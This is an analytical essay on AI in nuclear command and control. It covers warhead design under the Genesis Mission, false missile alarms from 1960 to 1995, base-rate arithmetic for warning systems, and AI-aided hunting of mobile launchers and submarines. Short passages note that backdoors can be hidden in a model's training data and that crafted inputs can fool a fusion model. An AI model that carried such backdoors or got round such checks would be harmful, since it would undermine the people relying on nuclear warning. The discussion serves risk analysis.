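The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, links the national laboratories' supercomputers and adds AI to them. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) put its budget at $5 billion and reported that the two laboratories would lead 13 projects, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. *Genesis is sold as AI for science* (Scoles, 2026) argued that the mission's first public challenges point towards nuclear weapons, although the Department of Energy presents it as a programme for scientific discovery.

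The first demonstration was Aires Tide, an 11-foot test vehicle without a warhead that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published by War on the Rocks, Williams described how the laboratories designed it. Engineers gave their specifications to a commercial AI model on classified computers with no outside connection, and the model produced thousands of options. Simulations narrowed these down, engineers and the model refined the remaining designs, and humans made the final choice. NNSA dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful tests and reported that producing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing (NNSA, 2026). This use of AI was decision support, since engineers had time to reject a design and a bad one would probably have failed in flight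 testing.

But Williams also wrote that Genesis would improve warhead designs and speed up production, and that the agency wanted "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned. He argued that this is not an arms race, because rivals have less reason to seek an advantage with new weapons if the United States can quickly answer with its own. Rivals might agree, or they might decide that they need the same capacity. They would have to decide without knowing whether a classified American computer was being used to check an old warhead or design a new one. The programme can therefore damage arms race stability even if humans approve every design.

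### When a model wrongly passes a weapon

Crews usually notice when maintenance software is wrong about an aircraft. A mechanic removes a part that the software flagged as faulty and finds it sound, or a part that it rated as sound breaks. Either result helps to correct the model.

Staff get much less feedback on warheads. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so its laboratories judge an ageing warhead from old test results, experiments on its materials and computer simulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes one approach, a "digital twin" that simulates an existing weapon in detail. If the twin wrongly shows that the weapon still works, staff return the weapon to service, and the mistake could go unnoticed for decades.

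The same memo rates this use as less risky than AI in early warning or decision support, although a poorly secured model could leak weapons data. That seems right for mistaken launches. The danger is to "always", the requirement that weapons work when ordered, and it could be large because one error might affect every warhead of a type. If the error were discovered during a crisis, leaders might suddenly doubt that they could retaliate. The opposite error, wrongly concluding that warheads were failing, would be easier to notice, but it might lead a government to replace them early or resume test explosions, and other states would probably respond.

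Inspectors can guard against defects that software misses by continuing to take apart some warheads chosen at random. Suppose one warhead in ten has a hidden defect. If inspectors open 22 at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one defective warhead (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). If software chooses the 22, and the defect is concentrated in newer warheads that the software rates as healthy, they may find none. Software that directs inspectors to suspicious warheads is therefore a useful addition to random checks, but it would be dangerous to save money by doing fewer random checks because the software is available.

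A second team with a different model provides another check. The laboratories' jointly trained model is only a pilot project so far, but it could weaken this check if scientists at all three came to rely on it, because the same error might then lead them to agree on a wrong answer. McDonnell and colleagues write that operators who use an AI system for years may stop looking critically at its output and miss all but its most obvious failures. Good performance probably makes this worse, since it gives people little practice at catching mistakes.

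False alarms are likely to be the everyday problem at guarded sites. McDonnell and colleagues suggest using software to monitor employees for signs that they have become a threat. If a site had 20,000 loyal employees and the software correctly cleared 99% of them, it would still flag 200. After investigating the first 150 and finding nothing, security staff might check the next one less carefully.

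### Choosing a path for the order

The case for AI in communications is that it could keep a damaged network working. McDonnell and colleagues imagine an attack that knocks out some of the satellites, and software that then finds and connects to commercial or allied substitutes. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He reasoned that signals would be going in a hundred directions, some compromised, and a human operator could not tell which ones.

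This would be decision substitution, even though routing seems a minor task, because the software would choose the path and nobody could check the choice in time. Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, because corrupted data might otherwise go unnoticed. But a person who can't tell a safe path from a compromised one can't catch that error.

Letting software choose an order's route may still be sensible. Missile crews check an order's codes whichever way it arrives, so a bad route is unlikely to produce a false launch order. A bad route could delay or lose a real one, but operators can reduce that risk by sending the order along several paths at once. A greater worry is that every message might come to depend on the routing program, which would make the program an attractive target.

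### Flaws that attackers can use too

Any new program gives attackers another target. If the program uses AI, they could also hide a backdoor in its training data or code, and the Federation of American Scientists memo warns that the owner of a large model might not notice it.

AI can also help defend a network. McDonnell and colleagues expected it to find vulnerabilities sooner, speed up repairs and detect unusual user behaviour. AI models have since become good at finding flaws in ordinary software, but an adversary can run the same kind of search. Defenders have the advantage of owning the code, but they have to repair every serious flaw and test each repair, whereas an attacker may need only one exploitable flaw.

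Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to nuclear command systems and control them covertly. Lindsay also warns that trying to do so could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis, so even a failed attempt can be dangerous.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game to study how people behave when they hold such a weapon or fear one. The game did not involve AI, but AI that finds flaws could supply the kind of weapon it featured. The researchers ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia. Teams of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a contested region.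 In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Each team wrote a response plan, choosing from 16 actions.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The second learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. The third was in both positions, and the fourth was in neither.

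| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Launched a nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, every team that used them had an exploit. Players seem to have trusted the exploit more than they should have. The handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same hedged language, yet players tended to believe in the exploit and play down the vulnerability. About 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario anyway. The exploit also encouraged counterforce attacks by other means. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario included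 counterforce, 39 also included a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command.

Fear had a milder effect than many scholars had predicted. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. But many teams tried to get round the vulnerability by delegating launch authority or automating it. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war.

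The percentages come from small numbers of teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% was roughly six teams and 11% roughly three, so the gap between those two groups could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for all nine of these teams having an exploit. The setting was also artificial, because no opponent answered the teams' moves, only 16% of players called themselves nuclear experts, and the researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. The game is evidence that confidence in a cyber weapon can tempt people into riskier plans, but it is weaker evidence of how often real leaders would choose such plans.

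Using AI to repair a country's own command software should reduce the temptation to delegate or automate a launch. But a government that also used AI to break into its rival's network would be in the position of the exploit-only teams, which launched nuclear attacks most often. Schneider and colleagues recommend building command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative paths, so that an attacker can never be confident of shutting a network down.

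## AI in early warning of missile attack

Crews at NORAD have only a few minutes to judge how credible a report of incoming missiles is. Supporters of AI in early warning think it could make the crews' assessments faster and more accurate, so that the president receives fewer false alarms and has more time to consider any warning.

### How sensors detect a launch

A ballistic missile gives off intense heat during the few minutes its engines burn. Six main American satellites detect this heat, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). They are in geostationary orbit, so each one keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and always faces the same region. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* explains that they can scan large areas and also focus on small ones.

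One satellite can give the direction of a flash but not its exact distance. Two satellites viewing it from different angles can fix its position in three dimensions. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines STRATCOM's 2011 rules for missile warning, which may have changed since. For regional warning, those rules let operators rate an area as fully covered only if two satellites could watch all of it.

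When a missile's engines stop, its heat fades and radars track it instead. A radar sends radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives the missile's position and speed. The missile is now mostly coasting, so a computer can project where it will land. But a radar cannot detect anything below the horizon. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, an official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, estimates that northern radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile and that infrared satellites might give 27. The satellites also provided separate evidence that could confirm or contradict the radar data.

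Specialists call the use of two physically different sensors "dual phenomenology". Each sensor can catch the other's mistakes. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile's plume but won't return a missile's radar echo, and the moon reflects radar but has no plume. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. If Blair's timeline is right, this can't be a strict condition for contacting the president, since the crews report their confidence at minute four and the radars detect nothing before minute ten. In a large surprise attack, officials would use the radar data to confirm or cancel a process that had already begun.

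### What AI could add

Rule-based software already does much of the work in early warning of missile attack. Machine learning might do it better by sorting signals, estimating trajectories, combining sensor data and detecting faults.

Early-warning systems must distinguish missiles from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and the afterburners of jet aircraft. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The software would have many examples to learn from. Hayes reports that the Colorado base that runs the satellites typically detects six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, and that hundreds may be fired in a day during a war.

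A real missile can also cause a false alarm if nobody knows where it is going. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual, but the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon's war room called an emergency conference, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo to the president's national security adviser. Software that narrowed the possible landing area sooner could make such conferences rarer.

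Combining data from several sensors, known as "fusion", can reveal what each sensor would miss alone. A faint heat signal and a faint radar track might each be too weak to report but convincing together. Saltini and colleagues expect AI fusion to reduce false positives, speed up the confirmation of threats and help tell warheads from decoys.

Agahi proposes using AI to spot unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

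### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960, five days after it began operating, a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which the system identified as a possible missile threat. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that NORAD received a warning of a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and that accounts differ on whether its staff panicked. Wainstein and colleagues describe a calmer response. NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false because the system had predicted no points of impact. Engineers later improved the filtering. An AI system would also have had the information that no impact points were predicted. It could have been given the moon's position too, but only if someone had thought to include it, and the designers had not considered the moon.

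On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet strike. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the live display, correcting early press reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers then checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

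Lin's conclusion that AI would almost certainly have reported an attack in 1979 depends on where the software got its data. He is probably right if it received the same processed data as the screens. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes unmistakable signs of an all-out attack, which a pattern-matching program would have recognised with high confidence. A program connected directly to the satellites and radars would have found no missiles and could have contradicted the screens within seconds.

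In 1980, NORAD's computers routinely sent messages that normally reported 000 missiles launched. On 3 June, some of the zeros became twos, so screens showed 2 missiles and then 200. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the screens at different command posts did not always match. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors showed nothing unusual. The error recurred on 6 June. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. AI would have had enough information to catch this error, but so would a simple rule that compared the outgoing messages with the sensor data.

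One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. By one account, he was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely, because Forden says the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m.

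The 1983 alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged to be false came from a real signal, sunlight reflected from high clouds. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a glancing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so as to maximise this reflection. The system, in service only since the previous year, reported five missiles with the highest confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He later said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and he also knew that the system was new.

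An AI system would have had the data on the flash and could have calculated the position of the sun. It could have used Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve many more missiles only if its designers had built in that expectation. The argument was also fragile, since Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. Horowitz and colleagues recommend a simpler improvement, which is to display what the sensors measured. Petrov's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", but the satellite had measured only a flash of light. A screen that read "flash" would have left the interpretation to him, though this would have added a step.

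On 25 January 1995, the sensors worked properly but people misread the data. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It headed away from Russia, but Russian radar crews thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine that would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. Radiation from such an explosion would make a layer of air 60 to 80 km up absorb radar signals (Postol 2022). One missile could therefore have been the start of a larger attack, and Petrov's reasoning would not have ruled that out. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Forden is fairly confident that Russia's satellites, which still monitored the American missile fields around the clock, showed Yeltsin that no massive attack was on its way.

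An AI system would have had the same radar and satellite data. The best evidence that the rocket was harmless was a launch notice issued beforehand, and the system would have had the notice only if someone had entered it or connected the system to diplomatic messages.

Forden argues that satellites resolved the 1979, 1980 and 1995 alarms by showing no massive attack. This supports investing in good sensors and in software that constantly checks command-post screens against sensor data. It is weaker support for software that decides whether a country is under attack, because none of the five cases required such software.

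### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a calm day is one in a million, and that the system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 10,000 days. Over a million such days, there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real.

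If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance of detecting an attack and *f* the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table applies this formula to five cases.

| Case (all figures invented) | Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day, original system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per 10,000 days | 1% |
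| Calm day, ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per 100,000 days | 9% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 10,000 days | 91% |
| Calm day, two independent sensors that must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per 100,000,000 days | 99% |
| Calm day, two sensors read by one shared model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per 100,000 days | 9% |

If AI cut false alarms tenfold, an alarm on a calm day would still be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Adding a second sensor of the original quality helps far more. If each sensor gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days and their false alarms are independent, both give one on the same day only once in 100 million days, and an alarm from both is about 99% likely to be real.

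That result assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose one AI model reads both sensors, and one time in ten when it misreads the first, it also misreads the second. The pair then gives a joint false alarm once per 100,000 days, and the figure falls back to 9%. A shared bug, a gap in the training data or a tampered input could each cause such joint errors. A fusion program may therefore improve each sensor's accuracy and still make the whole system less trustworthy. Designers could reduce the problem if separate teams built separate models for the satellites and the radars, and if crews could see each result before the software combined them.

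Even at the crisis figure of 91%, there is about one chance in eleven that a president who retaliated would be responding to a false alarm. The figure also depends on a political judgement about how likely an attack is. If leaders believed that the chance of attack that day was one in 1,000 when it was really one in 100,000, they would think the alarm 91% likely to be real when the correct figure was 9%. More accurate sensors would reduce the damage from this mistake but would not correct it.

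False alarms may also become more common in a crisis. Hayes found that in peacetime, regional warning crews had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, to guard against accidental reports. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce this to one. If false alarms became ten times as common in the hypothetical crisis, an alarm would be only about 50% likely to be real.

The calculation also shows why a confidence score can mislead. The 99.9% reported in the moon alarm of 1960 may have measured how closely the echoes resembled missiles rather than how likely an attack was that morning. The staff who doubted the alarm were in a better position to judge that likelihood.

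### False alarms and missed attacks

Requiring more evidence before a system sounds an alarm reduces false positives (alarms when there is no attack) but increases false negatives (missed attacks). In the invented example, requiring both sensors to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%. Accepting an alarm from either sensor would cut missed attacks to one in 10,000, but it would double the false alarms, and an alarm on a calm day would have only a 0.5% chance of being real. STRATCOM's rules describe this balance as adjustable and false reports as impossible to eliminate entirely.

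The United States tolerates more false alarms for some missile threats than for others. Regional commanders put speed first and accept more false reports, because short-range missiles arrive quickly and the usual response is to take cover or try to intercept them. Warning of a nuclear attack on North America is supposed to be unambiguous. But Hayes points out that both kinds of warning rely on the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, so a fault could affect both. A model tuned to catch every short-range missile could cause false alarms if someone reused it for nuclear warning without resetting its threshold.

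Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that American officials worried most about false positives, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a surprise attack that might destroy their forces. A country confident of its second-strike capability can better tolerate a missed warning. Wright warned in 2015 that China would discover bugs as it built a warning system, just as the United States and the Soviet Union had.

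Better software can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, which is the most convincing argument for AI in early warning. But each government chooses how to use the improvement. One that fears a disarming strike may use all of it to detect more attacks, and still have as many false alarms as before.

### Training and testing without an attack

Engineers can measure how well a system detects single missiles because they have many recordings of launches, but they have no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Wainstein and colleagues report that in 1966 and 1967 an American network that bounced radio signals off the upper atmosphere detected 198 of 210 Soviet long-range missile tests, or 94%. Nobody can say whether the detection rate would stay the same in a real attack, which might involve hundreds of missiles at once, along with decoys, jamming and nuclear explosions.

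The gap is wider for software that judges whether a launch is an attack. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could at best show that a rival was behaving unusually. Messmer warns that a model trained on other kinds of crisis might misread a nuclear one. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, add that operators may be unable to tell how a model reached its conclusion, so they would struggle to spot such a mistake.

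Simulated attacks can partly make up for the lack of data on real ones, but a model trained on them learns to recognise simulations. The false alarm of November 1979 came from a simulated attack, so such a model might have classified it as real with especially high confidence.

A low false-alarm rate is also hard to prove in service. To be 95% confident that a system gives no more than one false alarm per 10,000 days, engineers would need to see about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. Showing a rate ten times lower would take about 820 years. Running the software on old sensor recordings would save time and be well worth doing, but those recordings cover only conditions that have already occurred. New systems gave unexpected false alarms because of the moon in 1960 and sunlit clouds in 1983.

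An adversary might also create conditions that the training data lacks. Wainstein and colleagues noted that an enemy could deceive or black out the radars of the 1960s, but that the defenders could treat such interference as a possible sign of attack. Deception aimed at machine learning may leave no such sign, because specially crafted data can make a model misidentify something with high confidence. An attacker would find it difficult to fool satellites and radars at once, but corrupting one program that combines their data might have the same effect. The attacker could be trying to hide a real attack, or to fake one in the hope of starting a war between two rivals.

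### Where the saved minutes go

Messmer argues that AI could find patterns in sensor data faster than people can, giving leaders more time to decide and to calm the crisis. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect a launch at minute one and crews report at minute four, so instant analysis would save at most three minutes. The president's time to deliberate would grow from seven minutes to ten for missiles from Russia, and from nothing to about three for missiles from a nearby submarine. Software cannot shorten the wait for radar confirmation, because the missile must first rise above the horizon.

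AI might save more time by ruling out false alarms. NORAD needed eight minutes to rule one out in November 1979, more than half the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine. A month earlier, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The Pentagon telephoned Odom, then Brzezinski's military assistant, at four in the morning. He later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A program that immediately checked whether any satellite had detected a matching launch might have reassured him sooner.

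If AI saves time in early warning, the president will not necessarily get that time to decide what to do. Infrared satellites, which entered service in the 1970s, added about 12 minutes to the warning from radar. This gave leaders more time, although Wainstein and colleagues write that the satellites' main attraction was better information about an attack, which made it more realistic to choose a response that fit the attack. The extra minutes also made launch on warning more practical, and some of them went into a plan for firing sooner. In Blair's timeline, American silo missiles launch more than 20 minutes after the first detection, which would have been too late with only 15 minutes of radar warning. The National Security Archive reports Blair's view that once planners adopted a prompt-launch option in the late 1970s, older safeguards weakened, including the requirement to confirm that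 an attack was in progress.

Rivals could cancel out a three-minute saving by moving submarines closer or using faster missiles. Hayes also doubts that a warning system designed to detect ballistic missiles, even with AI added, can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones.

A government that wanted the president to have the extra minutes would need procedures that protect them. For example, it could require the crews to wait for radar confirmation even when the software gave a high-confidence warning at minute two. Commanders of silo-based missiles would probably resist such a rule, because their missiles might be destroyed during the wait.

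## AI in intelligence and surveillance

Missile-warning sensors detect an attack only after it has begun. Intelligence agencies look for earlier signs, such as submarines leaving port or crews loading weapons onto bombers, and AI lets them search far more satellite images and intercepted signals than people could examine. A government that can see that its rival's forces are not mobilising has less reason to fear a surprise attack, but it can use the same images to target those forces.

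In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear analyst at MIT, writes that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its initial processing of satellite images, because there are too many for people to handle alone. These images are the basis for much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional. Long thinks this use of machine learning has produced no risky results so far and may help prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

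Using AI to analyse surveillance images counts as decision support, since analysts usually have time to look at the images themselves. Whether it makes nuclear war less likely depends partly on what the country under surveillance thinks the images are for.

### Evidence that no attack is coming

A promise not to attack is weak reassurance, because a government planning an attack would make the same promise. According to Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing argued in 2018 that when nuclear-armed states distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions, more efficient reconnaissance could help by giving leaders more credible information.

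Surveillance can give more reassurance when an attack would need slow, visible preparations. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, documents how ready Soviet forces were in the early 1980s. Soviet bombers would have needed many hours, perhaps days, to get ready. Only 15 to 18% of the missile submarines were normally at sea, and the rest might have needed several days. Images of full harbours and quiet airfields were therefore good evidence that no all-out attack was close. But about 95% of the missiles in silos could launch within minutes, with no preparations for a satellite to see.

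*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND Corporation study based on three workshops, describes how reassurance could spread from one state to another. If no state could prepare an attack in secret, US allies would need less protection, so the United States could keep fewer weapons, and its rivals would feel safer. Geist and Lohn add that this requires all sides to have equally good intelligence, really peaceful intentions, and justified confidence in the intelligence.

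Equal access looks like the hardest condition to meet. If only one side has good surveillance, the other sees a threat and gains no reassurance. Geist and Lohn add that a state confident that it can predict its rival's reactions might take provocative steps that uncertainty would have discouraged.

### Arms control without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side to inspect the other's bases, although inspections stopped in 2020. Both countries now depend more on their own satellites to learn what the other is building, which strengthens the case for software that helps interpret the images.

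The Federation of American Scientists lists sorting satellite images and some kinds of verification among the lower-risk uses of AI that the US government should try first. Software can compare images of the same base over many months and flag a new silo or an extra launcher for an analyst to examine. Chen and Zhu also thought AI could help verify disarmament at nuclear facilities.

Software can't recover information that an image doesn't contain. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but the image can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. New START dealt with this by letting inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads. AI can make satellites a better, though still incomplete, substitute for the treaty's inspections.

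One group at the RAND workshops went much further and suggested an AI system that would monitor compliance and rule on violations without human input. This would be decision substitution, and it would probably fail for political reasons. A government accused of cheating could say that its rival had tampered with the software, and the other governments would still have to decide what to do about the violation.

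Verification is less threatening than other surveillance because it can use old information. A count of launchers is still useful if the images are a month old, whereas an attacker needs to know where a launcher is now. Rivals could therefore agree to share or collect images with a delay. This would help least in a crisis, when a government wants to know whether launchers have left their bases in the past hour. Images recent enough to show this might also be recent enough to guide a strike.

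### From finding a launcher to destroying it

As missiles became accurate enough to destroy silos, the United States, Russia and China put many of their weapons on submarines or, for Russia and China, on mobile launchers. To destroy a submarine or launcher, an attacker has to detect it, track it, and hit it before it moves away.

AI can contribute most to detection, by picking out a mobile missile launcher among thousands of other vehicles. The owner can respond by using decoys, or by changing a launcher's appearance slightly so that software misclassifies it. At one RAND workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could make it possible to track and target launchers. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that generate realistic fakes, replied that nearly all machine learning is vulnerable to this kind of deception. Both image recognition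 and the software that an owner could use to design decoys have improved greatly since then.

Tracking a mobile launcher requires repeated sightings, because a launcher that drives under trees or into a tunnel may come out somewhere else. An attacker therefore needs many sensors and a network that delivers their data quickly. Officials and researchers at the last workshop thought a country trying to protect its launchers should attack the sensors and the network rather than the AI.

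The weapon then has to arrive in time, and here better software helps less. A launcher driving at 30 km/h can be anywhere within 5 km of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 79 km² if it can go in any direction. After two minutes the area is only about 3 km². RAND's model of the problem, which uses more realistic assumptions, shows how much this matters:

| Weapon | Number needed to cover one mobile launcher |
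|---|---|
| 100-kiloton warhead on a ballistic missile | 5 |
| 475-kiloton warhead on a submarine missile with a ten-minute flight | 3 |
| Nuclear cruise missile fired from close by | 1 or 2 |

Even conventional weapons might destroy a hidden launcher if they were only a few minutes away. Geist and Lohn consider such weapons especially destabilising, because a threat to use them is much more believable than a threat to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, also sees an advantage in them. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview, he describes conventional weapons that circle near a launcher's hiding place and strike as soon as ordered. The United States would then not need to reserve two or three nuclear weapons for that target, and might eventually manage with a smaller arsenal.

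Vaddi shows how the United States could need fewer nuclear weapons, but doesn't address how the owner of a mobile launcher would react. A government that saw weapons suited to a disarming strike gathering near its borders might conclude that it had to fire its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement to keep such weapons a certain distance from mobile launchers. Inspectors could check this more easily than a limit on software, which is easy to copy and hide.

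### Can AI find submarines?

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks because light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater. Navies mainly search for them with passive sonar, which picks up the noise of their machinery and movement through the water. AI can help separate that noise from the sounds of ships, waves and marine life.

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics as ways to detect submarines. Only using AI to process passive sonar improved detection, and the improvement was incremental. The paper concludes that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are survivable today.

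A modest improvement in sonar would still leave most of the ocean unwatched, as a rough calculation shows. If AI let each sensor detect a submarine from 10% further away, the sensor would cover 21% more sea (1.1² = 1.21). A navy that could watch 2% of a submarine's patrol area could then watch about 2.4%. The navy would also need to follow every submarine it found and destroy them all at nearly the same time, since any that escaped could retaliate.

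Other writers expect faster change. *Transparent Oceans?*, an earlier Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warned that hiding missile submarines might become impossible. A 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, suggested that the oceans could become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi said he did not think this was close, while Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said he was "profoundly worried". He argued that AI needs much less signal to find an object in noise, and that governments are buying submarines meant to last for decades.

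Sanchez has the better evidence for the near term, because he assessed each technology separately, whereas McGuire extrapolated from a general trend. But McGuire's point about planning is still a good one, because the United States intends to rely on its next missile submarines for several decades, and a finding about near-term technology can't show that they will remain hidden for that long.

Sanchez's conclusion also applies only to submarines that are currently hard to find. Stefanick (2025) notes that American attack submarines can detect Russian and Chinese missile submarines more easily than the reverse, and might detect them as they leave port. Russia and China therefore keep their missile submarines close to home and try to make the surrounding waters dangerous for anyone hunting them. A small improvement in sonar could matter more against these submarines than against American ones.

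The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that Soviet leaders learned from an American spy ring how successfully the US Navy was tracking their submarines. Partly for this reason, they probably doubted in the early 1980s that the submarines would survive a surprise attack.

### How many launchers would survive

Small changes in an attacker's ability can greatly affect whether a country keeps its second strike. If a country has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, then on average 20(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*²⁰.

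| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.73 | 5.4 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of success at each of three steps (detecting, tracking and hitting a launcher) has only about a 73% chance of destroying it. To reach 95%, it would have to succeed more than 98% of the time at every step, which is a strong reason to doubt that a disarming strike is feasible. But once an attacker gets near that level, further improvements quickly become dangerous. Against 20 launchers, raising the chance of destroying each one from 90% to 95% means that one fewer survives on average, but it roughly triples the chance that all are destroyed.

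The two governments would interpret the same figures differently. At 0.95, the attacker faces a 64% chance that at least one launcher survives and can retaliate, which would deter almost any leader, while the defender sees a 36% chance of losing all its launchers.

Larger forces are much safer. With 100 launchers and the same 0.95 probability of each being destroyed, five survive on average and the chance that none survives is only 0.6%. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer likewise expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. A state worried about its arsenal's survival might therefore build more launchers. Chernavskikh and Palayer think fear of advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

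Assuming that each launcher's fate is independent can overstate the defender's safety. Suppose the attacker's software has a 50% chance of working and a 50% chance of being fooled by decoys. If it works, it destroys each launcher with probability 0.95, and if it is fooled, the probability is 0.05. On average ten launchers still survive, as they do when *p* is 0.5, but the chance that none survives rises from one in a million to about 18%. A single AI system that guided every strike could make the strikes succeed or fail together in this way. A defender can reduce the danger by hiding its weapons in several different ways, so that no one program finds them all.

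### Why fear can come first

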